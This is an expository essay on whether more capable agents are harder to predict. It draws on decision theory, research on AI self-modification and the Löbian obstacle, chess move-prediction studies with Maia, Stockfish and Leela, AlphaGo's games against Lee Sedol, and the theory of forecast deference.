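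If only the predictor finishes calculating, the prediction comes true, because the person never finds out what to avoid. A predictor who doesn't finish can only guess. Lewis and Richardson therefore accepted that for any predictor there could be someone who escapes prediction, and that for any such person there could be a predictor who succeeds. They rejected Scriven's stronger conclusion that a single person could escape every possible predictor. Giving the person unlimited time doesn't help, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither would ever stop calculating.

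The reply is logically sound and fits the narrow version of the copying argument. In both, whether a predictor can foresee an agent's actions depends on how much the predictor and the agent can each calculate.

### A known goal in a changed world

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) give the predictor unlimited computation but let it observe only what the agent does and what happens next. The predictor knows the agent's utility, the quantity the agent tries to maximize, and the agent always chooses the option it expects to yield the most. The agent is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it trained. As long as nothing changes, the predictor can work out from the data what the agent will do.

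Then something in the environment changes, and the agent knows about the change. What it does now depends on its internal model of the world, and many different models may fit everything the predictor has seen. Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable if the predictor can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under every model that fits, and strongly predictable if the predictor can rule out all decisions but one.

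The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two patients in five naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. In this group, treatment 1 works for everyone and treatment 0 works for half. In the rest, each treatment works for one patient in three. The AI has learned all of this correctly. Its developers now want to use it for people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to the first group's level.

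Three patients in five have never been observed at the new level, so treatment 1 may not be the better choice, even though it looks like it. These patients may differ from the others in fitness or in other ways that affect how they respond. The advantage of treatment 1 is the share of all patients who would do well on it minus the share who would do well on treatment 0, and it varies across the models the AI might believe. The patients who were already at the new level contribute 0.4 to the first share and 0.2 to the second. In the model least favourable to treatment 1, it fails for all the other patients and treatment 0 works for all of them, so its advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the model least favourable to treatment 0, those results are reversed, and the advantage of treatment 0 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

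The predictor could rule out a treatment only if the other one did better in every model that fits the data. The lower bound on each treatment's advantage over the other is negative, so the AI might choose either. Bellot and colleagues write out two models that fit all the data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 percent of patients after the change and treatment 0 works for 20 percent. In the other, treatment 1 works for 40 percent and treatment 0 for 80 percent.

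The example is also a problem for the claim about outcomes. Suppose that patients really respond as in the first model, but the AI has learned the second. It will choose treatment 0, expecting 80 percent of patients to do well, but only 20 percent will. The predictor knew the AI's goal and had seen it make the best choice every time in training, but couldn't count on a good outcome without reason to think the AI would also be competent in the new situation.

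More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Even if treatment 1 had worked for everyone at the relevant blood pressure and treatment 0 for nobody, the lower bound for treatment 1 would have been 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The predictor could rule something out only if more than half of the patients naturally had that blood pressure.

Relaxing the assumptions makes prediction harder. If the AI's beliefs about its training environment are slightly wrong, the bounds in one calculation fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the real measure in at least 90 percent of the cases where that measure is good, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed but nobody specifies what, both bounds fall to −1, at which point past behaviour rules out nothing.

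None of this depends on the agent being smarter than the predictor. A crude program with a hidden model of the world would be just as hard to predict. Greater competence can even help the predictor. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds get tighter when the agent is grounded in several environments, because fewer models are compatible with an agent that has correctly learned how treatments work under many conditions. Their theorems therefore don't support the idea that agents become less predictable as they become more capable, at least for a predictor with unlimited computing power and the same data. Knowing something about the mechanism that links blood pressure to the disease can also tighten the bounds.

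### Approving a successor

Deep Blue's programmers had to decide whether to run it without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection*, an encyclopedia entry that Yudkowsky edited, describes how they could justify running it. They understood how the program searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it was trying to win and was going about it effectively. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about an agent whose exact actions the reasoner can't predict. It matters most when the reasoner is a program deciding whether to build a smarter successor or rewrite its own code.

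Such a program can only describe its successor's actions in general terms, for example "whatever situation my successor meets, it will do at least as well as if it had done nothing". The standard theory of rational choice is little help here because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, it assumes logical omniscience, and a logically omniscient program would already know everything its successor was going to do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) write in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that engineers might be able to verify that a military drone will obey its rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war has far more room to come up with strategies that nobody expected.

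*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies a simple design for a cautious agent. The agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component may suggest another action if it supplies a mathematical proof that the action would be at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and acts on the suggestion only if the proof is valid. Anyone who trusts the underlying mathematics can be sure that the agent will do no worse than the default, without knowing what the component will suggest.

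Suppose this agent is considering a successor built in the same way. The successor will depart from its default only when it has a proof, so the agent seems to need just one more assumption, that whatever the successor proves is true. But if both use the same proof system, this assumption would let the agent prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove "if this statement is provable in this system, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. The agent could therefore prove that every action was at least as good as the default, and would have a reason to approve any of them.

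An agent that relies on ordinary mathematics avoids this contradiction, but then it can't use the argument to approve even a successor identical to itself. This difficulty is known as the Löbian obstacle. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, such an agent can trust only agents with strictly weaker reasoning systems. "Weaker" refers here to what the system can prove in principle, so a successor with slightly weaker axioms and a much faster computer could still be far more capable in practice.

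Too much trust causes a different problem, which Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next moment it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment, each time trusting its future self, so the button never gets pressed.

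One partial solution is for an agent to start with a strong proof system and give each successor a slightly weaker one, but an agent that starts at the seventh level can approve only seven rewrites. A more promising one allows an endless series of successors whose proof systems don't get weaker, as long as the agent trusts only certain kinds of conclusion. These include claims about what happens up to a given time, such as "the AI does not destroy the world before then". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) also discusses endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same obstacle in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, and proposes two that avoid it.

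The obstacle limits what an agent can prove, which is different from what it can reasonably believe. Deep Blue's programmers had no proof that it would beat Kasparov, and MIRI considered it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. But using probabilities doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system designed to avoid the obstacle this way ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

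Developers of self-improving programs have mostly turned to testing. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and looks for changes that make it better at programming tasks. In the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), doctoral student Alex Iacob explains that such an agent can only get as good as the test that scores it, so his team makes the test harder as the agent improves. Even a hard test only provides evidence about situations like those it contains, and the medical AI would have passed any test that left out the second drug.

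Proof is still useful when the property to be proved is narrow. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can modify its own rules, but only if each change comes with a proof that it extends the existing behaviour without disturbing it. A small, trusted program checks the proof. This checker accepted a change that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, because ordinary sums still gave the same results, and rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. A language model can propose the changes, and the checker doesn't need to be as ingenious as the model or predict its proposals. But the guarantee covers only the property in the proof, and "does not disturb existing behaviour" is much easier to state precisely than "is good for the patient".

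### Predictable patterns in unpredictable details

A process can be predictable on a large scale even when nobody is steering it. The path of each air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, according to *Prediction* (2010). Yet it is easy to predict that the air won't all gather in one corner. Physicists call moving to a less detailed description coarse-graining, and "White wins" is a coarse-grained description of a chess game.

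Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested how far this can go with cellular automata. Each automaton they studied is a row of black and white cells, and each cell's colour at the next step depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. Some produce such complicated patterns that the physicist Stephen Wolfram believed they were computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what the row will look like after a million steps is to compute every step.

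Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including rule 146, which produces seemingly random patterns. For rule 146, they counted a block of three cells as black only if all three cells were black. These blocks follow a simple rule in which a black block stays black only if the blocks on both sides are black. Solid black stretches therefore shrink from both ends, and no new ones form. We can predict that a solid stretch of 90 black cells will be gone after 45 steps without knowing the pattern around it.

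For the other 16 rules they found no coarse description, and they didn't know whether this was because none exists or because their computers were too slow to find one. The result for rule 110 is also limited. This rule can carry out any computation that a computer can, and it was the only one of the 256 that they knew to be irreducible. They could predict only that one pattern of five cells, white-black-white-black-white, never appears after the start, which doesn't help someone who has set up the row to perform a calculation and wants to know the answer.

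Yampolskiy cites this work as a practical demonstration that some features of a system can be predicted even when its details cannot. It does show this, but a predictable description may leave out everything the predictor cares about. Israeli and Goldenfeld also drew their conclusion for systems whose complexity comes from very simple rules. We expect a chess engine to win because it is trying to win and is stronger than its opponent, and neither reason applies to a cellular automaton.

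## What chess records show

Researchers can use chess records to test both halves of the claim. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free website that stores every move and rates every player. Researchers can measure how often a predictor correctly predicts the next move, how often the stronger side wins, and how both rates change with the players' skill.

### Better players can be easier to predict

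McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, did the first large study of how well programs predict human moves. They sorted Lichess games into nine bands by the players' rating, from 1100 to 1900 (the site average was 1525), and drew 10,000 games from each. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorize, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. About 500,000 positions per band remained, and the task in each position was to predict the human's move.

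The researchers first tested 15 versions of the chess engine Stockfish, which differed in how far ahead they searched. These versions chose the human's move between 33 and 41 percent of the time. Every version, even those weakened by a shallow search, matched stronger players' moves more often than weaker players' moves. The version that searched deepest matched the moves of 1900-rated players five percentage points more often than those of 1100-rated players.

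The likely reason is that Stockfish looks for the best move, and strong players find it more often. Weak players make many different mistakes, and knowing the best move is little help in guessing which mistake they will make. Better players are therefore easier to predict for a predictor that plays better than they do. This is compatible with Vinge's principle, which concerns predictors weaker than the agent, but it rules out the looser idea that more intelligent agents are harder for any predictor to predict.

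McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built the Maia models, nine neural networks that each learned from 12 million human games in a single rating band. The models predicted human moves with an accuracy of 46 to just under 53 percent, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Within the range of ratings used for training, even the worst Maia model predicted human moves more accurately than every version of Stockfish tested.

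*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings along with the position. It predicted 53 percent of moves correctly on average. Its accuracy was 51.7 percent for players rated up to 1600, 54.2 percent for those between 1600 and 2000, and 53.9 percent for those above 2000. The best of these predictors was therefore about as accurate for the strongest group as for the others. The deepest version of Stockfish in the same test again matched strong players' moves more often, with accuracy rising from 36.9 percent for the weakest group to 44.6 percent for the strongest.

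Both studies also found that good moves are easier to predict than blunders. Tang and colleagues explain that people are trying to avoid mistakes, so the mistakes they make are more random. Predictions are also more accurate when one move is much better than all the others, though many of these cases are trivial, such as recapturing a piece.

Predicting that a player will blunder is easier than predicting the blunder itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a network to predict whether the next move would lower the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. It was right 71.7 percent of the time on a test set in which half the moves were blunders. For positions that many people had reached, a similar network predicted with 76.9 percent accuracy whether more than a tenth of them had blundered. Both predictions are coarser than predicting the exact move, and the second is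 about a group of players rather than a particular person.

Knowing what a player has learned also helps predict their moves. In *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025) took principles from a chess textbook, such as controlling the centre and castling early, and wrote programs to track how far a game followed them. They report a 25 percent improvement over Maia in predicting intermediate players' moves. They studied only openings, where textbook advice is most specific, so the gain may not carry over to the rest of the game.

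### A weak predictor and ever stronger players

Most of these predictors play at least as well as the people whose moves they predict, but testing the claim requires a weak predictor that stays the same while the players get stronger, from beginners to grandmasters to engines. Ideally, the predictor would give a probability for every legal move, to show whether its surprisal keeps growing. Neither Maia study was designed as such a test, but both contain figures that come close to one.

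Maia 1100, the network that learned from the weakest players, can serve as the weak predictor. Tang and colleagues report that its accuracy was 51.5 percent for players rated up to 1600, 49.1 percent for the middle group and 45.9 percent for players above 2000. This decline fits the claim, but much of it may come from unfamiliarity rather than weakness, because a network that has learned from one kind of player is worse at predicting any other kind. Maia 1900's accuracy fell almost as much in the other direction, from 53.2 percent on the strongest group to 48.5 percent on the weakest.

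Another measure, perplexity, gives more support to the claim that stronger players are harder to predict. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely moves that a predictor is in effect choosing between. On a separate set of positions, Maia 1100's perplexity rose from 5.05 for the weakest group of players to 6.01 for the strongest. Maia 1900's training had made it more familiar with strong players, but its perplexity also rose, from 4.44 to 4.86, less than half as much as Maia 1100's.

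We can include engines among the players by using McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison of their programs. They gave every program the same positions and counted how often each pair chose the same move. If we treat the weaker program's move as a guess at the stronger one's, the percentages show how often the guess was right. Some of the programs were versions of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that starts out moving at random and improves by playing against itself. The numbers after "Leela" are the project's internal ratings, which aren't comparable with human ones, and the numbers after "Stockfish" are its search depths.

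| Weak predictor | Leela 1600 | Leela 2200 | Leela 2700 | Leela 3200 | Stockfish 5 | Stockfish 9 | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela 1000 | 44% | 36% | 31% | 28% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Maia 1100 | 39% | 48% | 54% | 57% | 38% | 41% | 42% |
| Stockfish 1 | 29% | 37% | 43% | 47% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

Consistent with the claim, Leela 1000 correctly predicts the moves of later versions less and less often as they improve. Part of this decline must occur because versions close together in training have had less time to diverge.

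Maia 1100 does the reverse. It correctly predicts the strongest Leela's move 57 percent of the time, more often than it does for any group of humans. Early versions of Leela play rather haphazardly, so nobody can predict their moves reliably. Later versions mostly play sensible moves, many of which would also occur to a weak human player. People also tend to be less consistent than engines, since the same person may choose different moves in the same position on different days.

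All three predictors are about as accurate on Stockfish when it searches deeply as when it searches shallowly, although the deeper versions are much stronger. Unpredictability seems to have levelled off here, a possibility the example of Kasparov and Mr. G left open.

So players do not become steadily harder to predict as they get stronger. A player who improves makes fewer random errors, which makes its moves easier to predict, but it also finds more good moves whose point the predictor can't see, which makes them harder to predict. The first effect seems to be larger among the weakest players, and the two may roughly cancel among the strongest, at least in these positions, which all came from games between ordinary players and often contained an obvious move. The percentages also count every move equally, but a predictor can guess most moves well and still miss the few that decide the game,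 as the example of the forty losing moves showed.

The figures more clearly support the other part of the principle, that predictability depends on the predictor's skill. As Leela gets stronger, its success rate at predicting the deepest Stockfish rises from 23 percent for version 1000 to 28, 35, 40 and then 47 percent for version 3200. Even a Stockfish searching to depth 11 chose the same move as the one searching to depth 15 only 69 percent of the time. None of these predictors came close to predicting all of a stronger engine's moves in a game.

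### What a rating predicts

Predicting who will win is much simpler, because chess players have a system for it. The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system in the United States in the 1950s, and as Regan (2017) recounts in *Chess and Informatics*, the World Chess Federation (FIDE) has used it since 1971. If player A is rated D points above player B, the standard formula gives A's expected score as

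E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 0.64, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The invented figures for Kasparov against Mr. G are a 65 percent chance of a win and a 25 percent chance of a draw. They give an expected score of 0.775, which corresponds to a lead of about 215 points.

The rating formula uses no information about the moves, not even which opening the players will choose. Ratings are calculated from past results, so it is no surprise that they fit those results on average. They are useful because the difference between two players' ratings also gives a reasonable forecast when the two have never played each other.

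The formula predicts only the expected score, though. An expected score of 0.91 might mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict whether the weaker player would ever win.

Upsets also happen when the rating gap is large. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) describes a win by the young Thai player Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn over Andrey Esipenko, who missed several strong attacking chances. If we assume Esipenko was rated 2700, the usual threshold for a super-grandmaster, the gap was about 840 points and the formula gives the weaker player roughly one point in 128 games. Upsets like this should happen occasionally when enough people play, and young players are often better than their ratings, which take time to catch up. Tang and colleagues mention Lichess players who are 2600 points apart. The formula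 would give the weaker player about one point in three million games, but nobody has played enough such games to check.

Small differences in moves can accompany very large differences in results. When Tang and colleagues changed the rating Maia-2 was given for the player to move, but kept the position the same, the move it predicted as most likely changed at most 22 percent of the time. The ratings ranged from about 1100 to above 2000, a gap at which the Elo formula predicts that the stronger player will score at least 99 percent against the weaker one.

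### Superhuman engines that fail to win

The formula uses the difference between two ratings, so a very high rating does not guarantee a win. The final of the Top Chess Engine Championship is a 100-game match between two engines far stronger than any human. In the season 14 final, which ended in February 2019, Stockfish won ten games against Leela, lost nine and drew 81, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. A spectator could have predicted with some confidence that any given game would be drawn, but had almost no reason to favour either engine.

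Draws have since become less common. In the final that ended in April 2026, Stockfish won 41 games, drew 36 and lost 23 against a newer engine called Reckless. This probably doesn't mean the best engines are less evenly matched, because the organisers choose the openings and can get more decisive games by starting from lopsided positions.

Stockfish's success is much easier to predict over a match than in a single game. Its 59 points out of 100 correspond to a lead of only about 63 rating points, and a bet on it to win a particular game would have lost more often than not. But if each game were independent and had those same odds, Stockfish would win a 100-game match about 99 times in 100. It had in fact won twelve seasons in a row by then.

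Draws have become even more common in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and may consult engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning the world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner, an earlier champion, had twelve more wins than losses. Strong correspondence tournaments now regularly end without anyone winning a game. The result of such a game is very predictable because both sides play so well that neither makes the mistake the other would need to win, as in tic-tac-toe, and not because one side outplays the other.

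### Starting without a piece

In handicap games, also known as odds games, the engine starts without one or more of its pieces. These games measure how large an advantage a human needs to beat a stronger opponent. Leela's developers have arranged them against titled players since 2024, and the results show that the strength of the players and the size of the handicap aren't always enough to predict who will win.

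Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) recounts two matches that Leela played without one of its knights. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat it, winning six games, drawing two and losing two. In December of that year Awonder Liang, whose rating was nearly the same as Navara's, won only one game, drew seven and lost six. Between the matches, the developers had replaced Leela's ordinary network with one trained specially to play with a handicap. The ordinary network was already superhuman at normal chess, but that was a poor guide to how well an engine could play from a bad position.

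Thinking time also matters. In most games of both matches, the human had three minutes plus two seconds per move. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion who had helped IBM prepare Deep Blue for Kasparov, played Leela at knight odds with an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), by Blass, quotes a forum post by Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the odds project, reporting that Benjamin won the match with two wins, five draws and one loss. A day later Kaufman reported that Fabiano Caruana, a much stronger player than Benjamin and then second in the world rankings, had scored half a point in nine fast games with the same handicap.

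Even grandmasters misjudge these matches. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura lost a fast match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight, then lost again 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook, which is worth more. Nakamura had expected the bigger handicap to make more of a difference and was surprised to lose the second time.

A tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025 tested rook odds at a slow pace. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to a dozen of them at once. Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). The same article estimates that a fair match at this pace would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds, or about 2600 at knight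 odds. Statistics from Leela's public games are probably biased in its favour, according to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*. In Jerusalem, prize money for wins and draws gave the players good reason to take every game seriously.

The humans usually lost because small errors added up while Leela kept the position complicated, and rarely because of obvious blunders. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody won a rook-odds game with a score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92 percent.

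Humans do win if they are good enough and the handicap is large enough. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive fast games against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, had a winning score, 20–14. The next best was Felix Xie, who lost 32–25.

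These games also allow predictions between the next move and the final result. Strong players can't say which move Leela will choose, but they know it will avoid exchanging pieces. Kaufman defends this policy by arguing that having eight units of material against nine is better than having four against five, whoever the opponent is. Players have also noticed that Leela will usually accept a draw by repetition while it is still far behind.

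A weaker player can exploit such habits. In the discussion under Kaufman's post, Pablo Restrepo, rated 2082 on Lichess, showed three games he had drawn against Leela at rook odds. He blocked the board with pawns and then moved his pieces back and forth, in one case until move 125. He could not foresee Leela's moves, but in a blocked position most of them made no difference.

### Move 37 and move 78

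The most famous example of a surprising move by a machine comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where few professionals would have considered playing at that stage. Some commentators thought at first it might be a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and professionals came to admire the move.

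The part of AlphaGo trained on human games gave a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. That is a surprisal of 13.3 bits, compared with 4.3 bits for a move with a 5 percent chance. AlphaGo chose the move after its search looked further ahead.

AlphaGo had already beaten Lee once when it played move 37, so spectators had reason to think the strange move was more likely to be a good idea than a blunder, and it was a good one. For the same reason, a queen sacrifice by a reliable chess expert is a good sign for the expert.

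In the fourth game, Lee played an unexpected move, the 78th, to which AlphaGo had also given a chance of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and its estimate of its chances of winning stayed high for several more moves before collapsing. Some of the moves that followed looked as odd as move 37 had, but these were bad, and Lee won the game. AlphaGo had won the first three games, so observers who relied on its record could have badly misjudged these moves. A record of success shows how reliable an agent usually is, but Lee had found a position in which AlphaGo was much less reliable than usual. Moves 37 and 78 are only two examples, remembered because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often a strong program's surprising moves turn out to be good.

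### Teaching people an engine's ideas

Professionals studied AlphaGo's games, and moves that once looked alien became part of ordinary play. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn more deliberately from AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself.

The researchers looked for concepts inside AlphaZero's neural network. They compared the network's internal activity along the line of play AlphaZero preferred with its activity along inferior lines, and searched for patterns that distinguished the two. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from a few example positions, and discarded those that already seemed to be present in human games. The remaining patterns looked both new to people and possible to learn.

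Four leading grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and finally they tried new positions built on the same concepts. All four did better after studying than before. Tang and colleagues cite the work as evidence that AlphaZero has knowledge that humans lacked but can learn.

Since the right answer was AlphaZero's choice, the grandmasters' scores also measured how well they could predict AlphaZero. Teaching narrowed the capability gap, at least in the positions tested, and so made AlphaZero's moves easier for them to predict, although the program hadn't changed. This agrees with the copying argument, because the grandmasters became better at predicting the moves by becoming better at finding them.

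The experiment had four participants and no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual puzzles. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so the grandmasters weren't tested on the parts of AlphaZero's play that are hardest to teach.

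## What forecasting tournaments show about better forecasters

A chess novice can't predict Kasparov's next move but expects him to win. Similarly, an amateur election forecaster can't predict what probability a professional will give a candidate, but expects the professional to score better once the votes are counted. In forecasting, the probability is the action and the score is the outcome. We can calculate exactly how the two are related, which nobody can do for chess.

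The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 stands for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. If you gave an event a 30 percent chance and it happened, your score is 0.7² = 0.49. If it didn't happen, your score is 0.3² = 0.09. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

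### Guessing the expert's number

Suppose you trust a forecaster completely on some subject. *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes this attitude towards a local weather forecaster: if her probability for rain is 60 percent, so is yours, and the same goes for any other number she might give. This limits what you can believe before you hear from her. Your own probability has to equal the average of the numbers she might give, weighted by how likely you think each one is:

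P(rain) = Σ P(she says x) × x.

If your estimate were 30 percent but you expected a better forecaster to say 40 percent on average, you would expect to raise your estimate to 40 after hearing her, so you should raise it now.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed this rule for a person's own future opinions and named it Reflection. As Briggs states it in *Distorted Reflection*, your current credence in a proposition (how strongly you believe it) should equal your expected future credence. In *Disagreement is unpredictable*, Hanson (2002) proved the related result that people who start from the same prior beliefs cannot publicly predict whether another's later estimate will be higher or lower than their own.

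For example, suppose you give an event a 30 percent chance, and you think the expert will say 90 percent with probability 0.25 and 10 percent with probability 0.75. The expert's average forecast is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, which matches yours, as it should. Your expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If the expert says 90 percent, you will expect the expert's score to be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and the answer is the same if the expert says 10 percent. You don't know which forecast the expert will give, only that 10 percent is more likely, but you expect the expert's score to be less than half of yours either way.

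The expert's forecast will probably be lower than yours here, since that happens three times out of four. But the average difference is zero, because a 75% chance of a forecast 20 points lower exactly balances a 25% chance of one 60 points higher.

The gap between the two expected scores is 0.12, which equals your variance for the expert's number: 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12. The two are equal for any expert whose number you would adopt, so the harder the number is for you to predict, the more you expect the expert to beat you by. In chess, the two halves of Vingean uncertainty depend on different capability gaps, but here the variance measures both.

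All this assumes that the expert's forecasts track events. A random imitator of the expert would say 90 percent a quarter of the time and 10 percent otherwise, without looking at the question. You would assign the same probabilities to its forecasts as to the expert's, but its expected score is 0.33, which is worse than yours by 0.12, the same margin by which the expert's is better.

On any one question like this, the expert has a 90 percent chance of scoring better than you, and across a hundred independent questions the expert is practically certain to score better overall. These odds are the same whether the expert has seen a poll that you haven't or has drawn a better conclusion from polls you have both read. Forecasting therefore mixes two kinds of ignorance, missing information and weaker reasoning, while the drive to the airport and the chess game each involve only one.

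### When to keep your own number

An expert may know more than you and still not deserve this kind of trust. Suppose that events the expert calls 90 percent likely happen only 60 percent of the time, and events the expert calls 10 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time. The expert's expected score is then 0.21, no better than yours. If you treated the expert's 90 percent forecasts as 60 percent and the 10 percent forecasts as 20 percent, your expected score would improve to 0.18.

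People can sometimes foresee which way an opinion will move because they know something will distort it. Van Fraassen (1995), replying to critics of Reflection, notes that most of their counterexamples resembled the story of Ulysses. Ulysses knew he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. He could predict what he would want then, but this gave him no reason to want it beforehand.

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that nobody can follow Reflection when experts are unsure whether they deserve the trust. In one example, the situation is either A or B, and the ambiguous evidence justifies 70 percent confidence in A if the situation is A, but only 40 percent if it is B. If you learned that 70 percent was the justified level, you could infer that the situation was A, so you should become certain of A instead of 70 percent confident.

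It would still make sense to prefer the justified opinion to your own. If you start at 50 percent, you expect a Brier score of 0.25 for yourself and 0.125 for someone with the justified level of confidence. But the average justified level is 55 percent, so you can predict the average direction of the disagreement. The rule that your number must equal your expectation of the expert's can therefore fail even when the expert forecasts better than you.

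Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that their own opinion was the expert's. Dorst and colleagues object that this permits deference to someone who is always wrong. They describe a supposed expert who assigns 80 percent probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. This person could work out the truth after learning that their opinion was the expert's, so deferring to them satisfies New Reflection, but anyone who bet on their actual opinions would lose every time.

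Dorst and colleagues propose that you defer to someone when you would rather use their opinions than your own to make any decision. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting that person's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. On this account, being unable to predict the direction in which an expert will disagree with you is a common consequence of deference, but not what defines it.

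Deference can also be limited to particular subjects. Dorst and colleagues point out that you would trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. In the Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a certain kind of treaty to slow down AI. They answered 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He didn't adopt either number, arguing that such systems have less of a record on long-term and very unusual events. He more or less admits that this conclusion was convenient for him, because his own movement was putting its money and energy into getting such a treaty.

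### Do the same forecasters keep winning?

You need a reason to think someone's past success will continue before you can predict that they will forecast better than you. The best-known evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams gave probabilities for hundreds of geopolitical questions, such as whether there would be a violent incident in the South China Sea in 2013. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Tetlock and Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and called the top 2 percent each year "superforecasters".

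In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report a correlation of about 0.65 between a forecaster's results in one year and the next. About 70 percent of superforecasters kept that status the following year, compared with the roughly 2 percent expected from luck alone. Some of this persistence may come from teamwork rather than individual skill, because the project put its superforecasters on teams together, and working in teams made people more accurate.

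The results of shorter contests are much less predictable. The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal competition of about fifty questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. Of the ten best humans in spring 2026, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer round, according to Astral Codex Ten. One AI system that had done well in spring had dropped to fortieth. So we can fairly safely predict that a strong forecaster will do well over several hundred questions, but not that they will finish near the top in a particular season.

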